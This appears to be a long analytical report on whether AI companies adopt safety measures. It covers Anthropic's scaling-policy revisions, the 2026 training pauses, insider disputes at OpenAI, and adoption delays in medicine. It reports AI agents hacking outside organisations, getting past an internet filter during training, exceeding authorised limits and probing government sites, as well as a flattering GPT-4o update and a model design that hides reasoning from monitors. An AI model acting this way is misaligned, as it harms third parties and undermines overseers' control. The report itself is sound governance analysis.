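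Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cited competition in an interview with *TIME*, saying it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also quotes this remark. Anthropic's policy also makes the argument about uneven adoption, and adds that careful companies that stopped would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models.

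In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) cites two other problems alongside this one. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the same tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. The company had expected that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but an uncertain crossing is not very persuasive.

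Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version and had argued for the change for about a year, gives a more candid account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy seemed to require Anthropic to protect its models against theft by states once they reached certain capabilities, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that this would happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

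Karnofsky also says staff knew that if they declared a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a unilateral pause or slowdown, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

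Suppose a company's experts think there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. They can say so without much discussion if crossing it only means publishing an additional report. But if it means stopping for a year, colleagues will examine every assumption that points towards the threshold far more critically than those that point away from it. The experts' estimate can then fall even if they are honest throughout. A company may therefore be least likely to trigger the promise with the harshest consequence.

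On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its first threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Had the model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case about the model's goals, which is much less burdensome than a pause. Relying on subjective judgement left considerable room for the pressure to distort the decision, though the episode doesn't show that it did.

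Karnofsky says he never intended such policies to produce a unilateral pause. He helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and METR's introduction to it suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. He admits that the policy easily gave the impression of a binding commitment, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that. He doesn't believe any frontier company will pause or significantly slow development on its own because of this sort of policy.

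### The case against the change

Mowshowitz partly agrees. He prefers a company that withdraws a promise in advance to one that quietly breaks it before a release, and he thanks Anthropic for its honesty. But he argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. In his view, the company now offers only statements of intent, which outsiders can believe or not. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, another critic, who thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. Habryka therefore thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, but also that it deserves to be held accountable for doing so.

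Williams and Freund at first viewed the change negatively but became more positive. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, so they didn't think the world had lost much protection. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and then used its escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. They still expect the change to make the release of models with unacceptable risks more likely, because the pledge had made such a release more damaging to the company's reputation. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the transparency measures that came with them.

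These measures are a roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its own progress in public. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and performance reviews to provide much of the incentive that was meant to come from the threat of a pause. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of the goals, which were to launch ambitious research projects on security and to complete an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is an easy test of the incentive, and a better one will come when meeting a goal would delay a product.

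The new version contains some promises to delay, but it reverses the default. Suppose Anthropic builds a model capable enough to need protection against foreign governments, and can't tell whether its two closest rivals have that protection. Under version 2, Anthropic needed the protection unless it could point to a rival that was going ahead without it. Under version 3.0, it has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that all the relevant rivals have made a strong case for the safety of their own models. Companies keep most of their security secret, so Anthropic will often lack such evidence, and the policy then doesn't require a delay.

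In another new clause, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and could match it at a similar or lower cost. It won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime. The clause should make Anthropic more likely to adopt a low-cost technique that already works at another company. It does little for a technique that no competitor has tried, or that a competitor uses without disclosing it.

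Anthropic has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.1, in April 2026, made explicit that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews of risk reports. Version 3.4, dated 8 July, reduced the number of employees entitled to read unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to a guaranteed minimum of 200.

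The threshold for automated AI research has changed most often. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, merged it again in February 2026, and redefined it in April and July. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if the overall rate of AI progress is constant or falling, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might just continue. It wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, which it admits has been hard to define. Each revision may be an improvement, but a forecaster who asked in 2024 whether Anthropic would act on this threshold would have had to check after each one that the question still meant the same thing.

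### What other companies did with their promises

In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the level of risk had actually changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Outsiders cannot stop OpenAI from concluding that these conditions have been met, but the public announcement would at least let them object.

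In its first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind left itself a choice by saying that if a model reached an early-warning level before the safeguards were ready, it would either put development or release on hold or take other precautions. In its February 2025 revision, the company added that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. In a framework published the same month, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk and not to release one that posed a "high" risk until it had reduced the risk.

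By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had concluded that all four companies had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause near a danger threshold. According to Axios, the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The Institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its reviewers may judge ambiguous edits harshly. But it is clear from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies that both companies moved towards making their conduct depend on what competitors do.

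If several companies make their safeguards conditional on one another, one company's decision to drop a safeguard can affect the rest. Suppose three companies will each keep an expensive safeguard only as long as both of the others do, and each has a 10% chance per year of dropping it for its own reasons. The chance that all three will still have it after a year is 0.9³, or about 73%, and otherwise none will. If they decided independently, 90% of them would be expected to keep it. Real clauses are looser because they allow a company to lower its safeguards but don't require it to, though one defection could still lead others to follow.

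### Three thresholds that companies reached

Changes in wording matter less if companies still act when a model reaches a threshold. The table shows three cases in which a rating called for safeguards.

| Case | Promise | Action | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Stronger protection against misuse and theft | Activated both as a precaution | Narrowed the security standard eight days earlier and had not defined ASL-4 as first promised |
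| OpenAI: High biology rating for ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Adequate safeguards before release | Released it with additional safeguards, without firm proof of the danger | OpenAI itself judged what was adequate |
| OpenAI: Critical cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Adequate safeguards during development as well | Limited access to the full cyber capabilities | Some internal work fell short of the stronger controls until August |

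In all three cases the company took substantial action. OpenAI and Anthropic both applied their biological safeguards without conclusive evidence that their models would help a novice make a weapon. Nine months after its decision, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company determined to avoid the burden of these safeguards could have used that uncertainty as an excuse.

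Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models wouldn't have become as hard to jailbreak without something very much like the policy. By his account, researchers prioritized constitutional classifiers largely because the policy created pressure for them. Engineers then had to build the classifiers into products and keep them fast. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked harmless requests, decide which customers deserved an exemption, and make sure that resellers used the same protection. Most of these people had other priorities, but a published goal, backed by management and by an official responsible for meeting it, gave them a common reason to cooperate.

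This is the best evidence that a framework can get a published technique into production. It comes from an employee with a stake in the policy's reputation, though he criticizes the policy elsewhere and isn't sure that the classifiers deserved all the effort. He is less enthusiastic about the security half of ASL-3. Staff disagreed about whether the standard required protection against technically skilled colleagues who already had access to the model. He thinks that protecting against them was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the easier standard, which leaves them out, even without one of its main new measures, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The focus on model theft may also have drawn attention away from ordinary security work.

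Karnofsky concludes that a public goal works best if it is ambitious but achievable. The three cases fit this, since each company could keep its promise and still sell a product. Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 at a reasonable cost to the company. Nobody knows what it would have done if the classifiers had needed another year of work, but a version 2 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives a hint, stating that if the company couldn't put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would reduce the risk by other means until they were ready.

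Astra is the most demanding of the three cases because OpenAI's promise for a Critical model also covers development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet its strengthened controls. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, limiting the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The rating changed how OpenAI built and sold the model but didn't keep it off the market for long.

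### The pauses of 2026

Over three months beginning in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their most important work. A forecaster who had read only the safety frameworks before then would have expected very little voluntary restraint.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After another incident on 20 September, it said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

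Anthropic's restraint was less visible. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company said that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks. Later in the year it accepted a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model.

A series of incidents is the obvious cause of most of this. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month, and the August pauses followed. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and paused work of the same kind. According to the Press Trust of India, the trigger on 20 September was an agent that got past a filter on internet access during training and sent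 questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked OpenAI's second pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites without permission.

The safety frameworks explain less about why the companies paused. In February, Anthropic had removed its pledge to pause, so the pledge can't have caused a pause in August. Anthropic isn't known to have paused training in the 29 months the pledge was in force. In version 3.4 of its framework, it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its specific commitments don't cover, which leaves the decision entirely to the company. OpenAI's pause in internal work on Astra does look like an effect of its framework, which requires safeguards during development. But OpenAI announced the pause less than three weeks after tracing the Hugging Face attack, which had just demonstrated the kind of danger the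 rating concerns. It's unclear whether OpenAI would have interpreted its rule so strictly without the attack.

Karnofsky's forecast that companies wouldn't slow down significantly because of a policy has therefore held up. The broader claim that competition rules out every voluntary pause, which he didn't make, is false. Greenblatt's expectation that safety concerns would cause only short delays has also held up fairly well, at least for the pauses whose length is known.

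An incident probably changes the decision in three ways. It replaces an uncertain estimate of danger with an event that executives, lawyers and politicians can understand, which removes the ambiguity that weakened Anthropic's thresholds. It also makes carrying on riskier, because a second attack on an outside company would look far worse than the first. Finally, a pause after an incident can end when engineers have repaired the fault, whereas a pause under the old pledge had no clear end, because Anthropic might have needed years to meet the higher security standards.

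Timing may then matter a lot for a new technique. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a method for confining AI agents adds 10% to the cost of training, and that the chance of developers adopting it is ordinarily 5% per year. In the months after a serious escape, that chance might be 40%, but only if the method is ready to use. A research group that finishes it a year later may find the companies have already chosen something else. The three months from July to September are the only period of this kind so far, so nobody can estimate the real difference with any confidence.

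Much of the paused work later resumed. OpenAI restarted its largest training run at the end of August and released Astra the following week. It said it would end the September pause only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Its November agreement with METR includes an assessment of one large training run, so by then OpenAI was either training at that scale again or preparing to. Anthropic released another model in November. Restarting isn't evidence of failure if the companies fixed the problem first, but outsiders have little way of checking whether they did.

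### Promises that became legal duties

Until 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked mainly its reputation. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

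Regulation has so far had its clearest effect on disclosure. California's reporting rule makes it harder for companies to publish safety reports late, as Google and xAI did in 2025, and the EU's marking requirement prompted OpenAI to announce its text watermark. Both rules require companies to produce something officials can see. It is harder for officials to establish whether a company tested a model for long enough or set a threshold in the right place.

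The first public accusation under SB 53 led to a dispute over the meaning of a commitment that the company had written itself. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that at this risk level OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own, and that the company had released the model without them. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that those safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act independently for long periods, and that the wording of its framework was ambiguous.

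A law that punishes broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pledge less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it had argued for the change internally for much longer and doesn't give the law as a reason. It also meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so the pledge in its voluntary policy may never have been enforceable in California. Forecasters can treat a promise as binding only if the law covers the document that contains it.

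Some of what replaced the pledge may owe more to the law than to Anthropic's goodwill. Williams and Freund note that its new risk reports contain much the same information that California and the EU's code of practice already expect from developers. Voluntary frameworks have also influenced the law. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of its own, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later made such frameworks compulsory. Karnofsky concludes from his discussions with policymakers that it is much easier to require something that developers already do than something that none of them does. A technique may therefore need one or two voluntary adopters before a law can require the other developers to use it.

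The EU's penalties are stronger than California's. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The EU's rules had already applied for a year without fines. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic began in the same weeks as the Commission's power to fine, but they have a more obvious explanation, so they aren't good evidence that penalties change conduct. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet about compliance with it.

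The White House accord of September 2026 is closer to the old voluntary promises, since no court can enforce it. But unlike most frameworks, it has a deadline, so after 31 December anyone can count how many of the six companies have hired an auditor.

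## Insider accounts: safety staff and commercial pressure

Companies rarely publish the internal debates that precede a release. Current and former employees have described some of them to reporters, in resignation letters and, in 2026, under oath. Most accounts concern OpenAI. The best documented are about computing power for a research team, the time allowed for safety tests, and an update that made a model flatter users.

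### The pledge of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI far more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when both men resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount.

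Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that its computing power came out of the ordinary company budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Researchers can also ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions.

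The pledge's vagueness makes the shortfall hard to measure. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the last year. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later reported that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If both percentages refer to the same total, that is less than half of what 5% a year would have required. OpenAI could still have caught up in the fourth year, but it closed the team after ten months.

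Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, who was back as chief executive within a week. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the team had lacked computing power from the start. Losing Sutskever may therefore have worsened the shortage without causing it.

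OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Leike wrote when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked him and said the company had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They wanted to concentrate on testing models under development and spend less effort on theories about future ones. In the passages Kahn quotes, they didn't address the 20%.

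The dispute affects how to read the history of weak-to-strong generalisation, which this team published. The method wasn't ready, but its inventors were short of computing power, and many soon left. Fortune (2024) listed Collin Burns, the paper's lead author, among the departures in August. That month, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had gone. More resources might not have made the method ready. Kahn's source said only that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

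### One week to test GPT-4o

In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o that spring. The launch was the first big test of the company's new Preparedness Framework. Staff complained about the schedule, but the testers had to fit their evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week. Three people familiar with the matter told the *Post* that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. One said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

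A member of the team that ran the tests, speaking anonymously on its behalf, confirmed that they had taken place in a single week but defended them. He had discussed the tight schedule with Murati and other leaders in April, and they had agreed that if the tests showed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed beforehand and had evaluators ready in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time to analyse them.

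He thought a week had been enough to complete the tests, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team didn't want to repeat it. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners. She said OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

The fallback was a real safeguard because it let OpenAI respond to a bad result without missing its launch date, but it could only help with dangers that the testers found within the week. The case shows OpenAI using a safety technique on a major release while refusing to let it delay the launch. It doesn't show the company knowingly releasing a dangerous model, since employees expected GPT-4o to pass and the newspaper reported no sign that it should have failed.

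### The update that flattered users

The third dispute, which OpenAI has itself described, was over an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model tried to please users, even by validating their doubts or encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had changed several parts of the training at once. One change rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs up. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

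Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model at length said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to launch the update despite these impressions. It hasn't said who made the decision, or whether any tester explicitly asked for a delay.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later to reduce the flattery, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company later called the launch "the wrong call". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when the update was released, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

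None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but this work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI did test for hallucinations and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to block launches. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

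OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression. In its account, OpenAI mentions no deadline or competitor. Commercial pressure may still have played a part, because the company gave testers' doubts less weight than evidence that users liked the product, and user approval also matters to the business. Such pressure could have influenced the launch without anyone choosing profit over safety, if the company trusted the numbers it already collected more than the judgement of a few employees.

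### Who can block a release

In all three cases, executives or unnamed decision-makers could disregard what safety staff wanted, and the companies' own rules allow this. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or someone he designates can reject it. The board can reverse the chief executive's or designee's decision.

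Other companies divide authority over releases differently. Under the second version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided together. At Google DeepMind, internal councils approve the plan for handling a model that reaches a warning level. At Meta, senior leaders decide. xAI has no known procedure linking a threshold to a release. None of these arrangements lets the people who run the tests block a release on their own.

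A company can also skip the review. Two former OpenAI employees described such problems in 2026, when a court in Oakland heard Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Altman of betraying the company's charitable mission. Murati, OpenAI's former CTO, said in recorded testimony that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviews releases (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). When a lawyer asked if she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no.

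Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before that board evaluated it. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), she didn't think the model was very dangerous, but she objected because she wanted the company to follow its procedures reliably before the technology became more powerful. The right to block a release has little effect if a business partner can release the model first.

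OpenAI's board has the strongest formal power, but November 2023 showed how hard that power is to use. The board fired Altman, the staff rebelled, and he returned while several of the members who had removed him left. Courthouse News reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from one former member, Tasha McCauley, to argue that Altman had prevented the board from pursuing OpenAI's mission. The board fired Altman over his honesty and leadership more generally, not to stop a particular model, but later directors know that members who overrule him may end up leaving the board.

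A company's leaders also decide whether a model has reached the threshold that would require them to stop. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, outside experts argued that the models involved might already be dangerous enough for OpenAI's policy to require a pause in their development (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, 25 July 2026). About two weeks later, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

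Anthropic has proposed strict limits on any government power to overrule AI companies. It privately circulated a draft federal law under which the government could halt training only if the Commerce Secretary personally took the case to a single court in Washington and the government proved an imminent risk. The order would expire after 45 days. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin objects that this would mostly leave companies to decide for themselves, though he understands why Anthropic doesn't trust the Trump administration with more discretion. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the parts that override state laws.

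### Resignations and dismissals at several companies

Similar disputes occur outside OpenAI. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google's head of AI governance had overruled members of her team who thought Bard, later renamed Gemini, wasn't ready for release because it could cause harm. She replied that she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who then approved a limited experimental launch. As with GPT-4o, the two sides agreed that staff had raised concerns but disagreed about whether the company had dealt with them properly.

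Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 9 September 2026 because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that important staff still at the company publicly endorsed his view that the industry might be racing towards catastrophe. They had more to lose than Coxon, who had already left. But he objected to the race as a whole, so his resignation provides little evidence of how Anthropic handles requests for a particular test or safeguard.

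Amodei called for slower development three days later. Coxon's resignation may not have prompted the call, since the summer's incidents had already given Amodei a reason to act. Wiblin thinks such pressure often works, because many people in the companies want to do the right thing and the companies worry about losing talent. If he is right, a resignation can suggest that safety staff lost an argument and also give the company a reason to listen to them next time.

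Another senior safety employee, David Robinson, left OpenAI that autumn. He had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 major launches. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called for AI companies to run like nuclear plants. In his resignation essay, quoted in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (thezvi), Robinson wrote that as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, agreed that AI companies had adopted too few safety practices from other fields.

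Robinson's complaint suggests that companies may neglect some techniques because nobody on the staff has used them or thought to propose them, rather than because a manager rejected them. Unusually, his account doesn't depend on a single refused request. But he could only describe the colleagues he knew, and thezvi's claim that Anthropic has a better safety culture rests largely on conversations with people there.

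OpenAI's dismissal of Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October is harder to interpret. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Greenblatt. The investigation began after a September article about Astra, whose design reportedly improves its performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people. The three had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep that reasoning open to inspection, and they deny breaking any rules.

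ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three safety researchers for putting safety before its near-term interests. OpenAI says that it found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. In the same statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI agrees with the researchers that the whole industry should commit to keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

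Outsiders can't settle the employment dispute because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. The reported reason for the leak inquiry may matter more to a forecaster. If Astra's design trades readable reasoning for performance, keeping a model's reasoning open to monitoring has started to mean giving up some performance, and OpenAI accepted at least some loss in its ability to see that reasoning. The public doesn't know whether the three researchers formally opposed the design or who approved it.

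Employees of Meta and xAI have revealed much less about such decisions. In court, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. A company with few public disputes may listen to its safety staff, but it may also employ hardly any or give them strong reasons to keep quiet.

### How much to trust the accounts

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back departing employees' vested shares, often a large part of their wealth, if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was fixing its paperwork. But Kahn's sources asked for anonymity partly because they feared losing their shares. Public criticism may therefore have increased after that month partly because people were freer to speak.

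Witnesses at the trial risked prosecution if they lied, and opposing lawyers could cross-examine them. But Musk owns a competing AI company and stood to gain if he won, and Murati also runs a rival to OpenAI. Shivon Zilis, a former board member who testified that the board had been extremely concerned about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with it, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

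The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict doesn't establish who was right about safety. The case concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, and the judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (AP, 2026, *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial*). Altman answered many of the accusations about his honesty by asking for the specific testimony or saying he wasn't aware of them (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

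Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve the most weight. Murati criticised Altman but also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive. Campbell, called as a witness by Elon Musk's lawyers, criticised OpenAI but rated it above Musk's own AI company. The member of OpenAI's testing team defended the GPT-4o tests but admitted they were rushed. OpenAI's admission about sycophancy is credible for the same reason, though denying the problem would have achieved little because millions of users had already seen it.

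People also leave safety jobs for reasons other than a dispute. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stopped leading OpenAI's Preparedness team but stayed at the company, announcing that he was happy to be building things again as an "intern", according to Obsolete. Altman told the *New Yorker* that his "vibes" didn't fit much of traditional AI safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* treats that remark as Altman's explanation for the departures. A difference in outlook could make researchers leave even if the company had granted most of their requests.

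### Why disputes can't supply an adoption rate

The accounts are most useful for showing what can stop a technique inside a company that officially supports it. Executives could cut the Superalignment team's budget, and after November 2023 the team had no sponsor to defend it. The GPT-4o testers had to work to a fixed launch date. The people who noticed the sycophantic update had no measurement to set against favourable user data. Someone proposing a new technique can plan for these obstacles, for example by making a test quick enough to finish before a launch and by agreeing in advance on what result would block the launch.

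It is hard to tell from insider accounts how often such obstacles defeat a technique, because disputes usually become public when safety staff lose. If a tester asks for another week and gets it, the disagreement is unlikely to lead to a resignation or a news story. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare public case in which safety objections prevailed.

Suppose safety staff at one company make 40 serious requests in a year. Managers grant 30 and refuse 10. One granted request and four refused ones become public. Outsiders see these five cases and conclude that the company refuses 80% of requests, when it refuses 25%. At a more secretive company, managers refuse 30 of 40 requests, but only one refusal leaks. That company appears in the news far less often, although it refuses three times as many requests.

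A forecaster would need to know how many requests staff made, including those that managers granted without argument. No company publishes a list of these requests. Embedded evaluators could compile one if they had access to launch reviews and staff could speak to them freely, but the current agreements don't require it.

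## How often safety research is adopted in other industries

Outsiders cannot count how many safety proposals AI companies have rejected. Medicine and car manufacturing have fuller records, so a forecaster might use safety measures proposed in those industries as a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. The share of those measures that were adopted would then be the base rate for a new AI technique.

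### Medicine's 17 years and 14%

The best-known figures come from medicine. *Optimizing Cancer Care Delivery through Implementation Science* (Adesoye, Greenberg and Neuman, 2016) gives them in a typical form, saying that it takes an average of 17 years for 14% of original research to become part of routine care. Neither number is a base rate for adoption, so they don't show that about one safety technique in seven would reach products after nearly two decades.

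Balas and Boren calculated the 17-year delay between research and patient care in *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000) by adding up estimates from separate studies. Journals took about half a year to accept a paper and another half-year to publish it, and databases took a few months to index it. Experts then took at least six years to include the finding in reviews and textbooks. It took another 9.3 years to get from textbooks to patients.

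Balas and Boren calculated the length of that last step from nine procedures. For each one, they divided the latest known rate of use by the number of years since the main trial. Flu vaccination, for example, had reached 55% about 29 years after its trial, a gain of 1.9 percentage points a year. At the average gain of 3.2 points a year, a procedure would go from zero to 50% use in 15.6 years. They then subtracted the 6.3 years that evidence takes to reach reviews and textbooks.

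"Reaching practice" here means that half of the relevant patients get the treatment, and the calculation assumes that use starts at zero and grows by the same amount each year. The time also varies widely around the average. At the rates in the same table, cholesterol screening would reach 50% in about 8.5 years and clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks in about 45 years.

Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on time lags in health research and found that they rarely measured the same thing. Only Balas and Boren's paper measured the time until research was used in practice. Balas and Boren relied on one study that gave a range of 6 to 13 years for a single step, and Morris and colleagues note that using the full range puts the total at 17 to 23 years.

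Researchers still repeat the 17-year figure despite these problems. In *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?* (2025), Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti looked at 135 recent articles that cite Balas and Boren and found that 77 repeated it. *So what?*, an article on the impact of implementation science, reports a similar but newer estimate by Khan and colleagues, who studied five cancer-control practices, including mammography and HPV vaccination, and found delays of 13 to 21 years, with an average of 15. But researchers can measure a delay only for practices that doctors eventually adopted, so an average delay leaves out the practices that never were.

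The delay also depends on how badly people want the result. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discussed during the pandemic why a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. Regulators authorised the first vaccines in less than a year.

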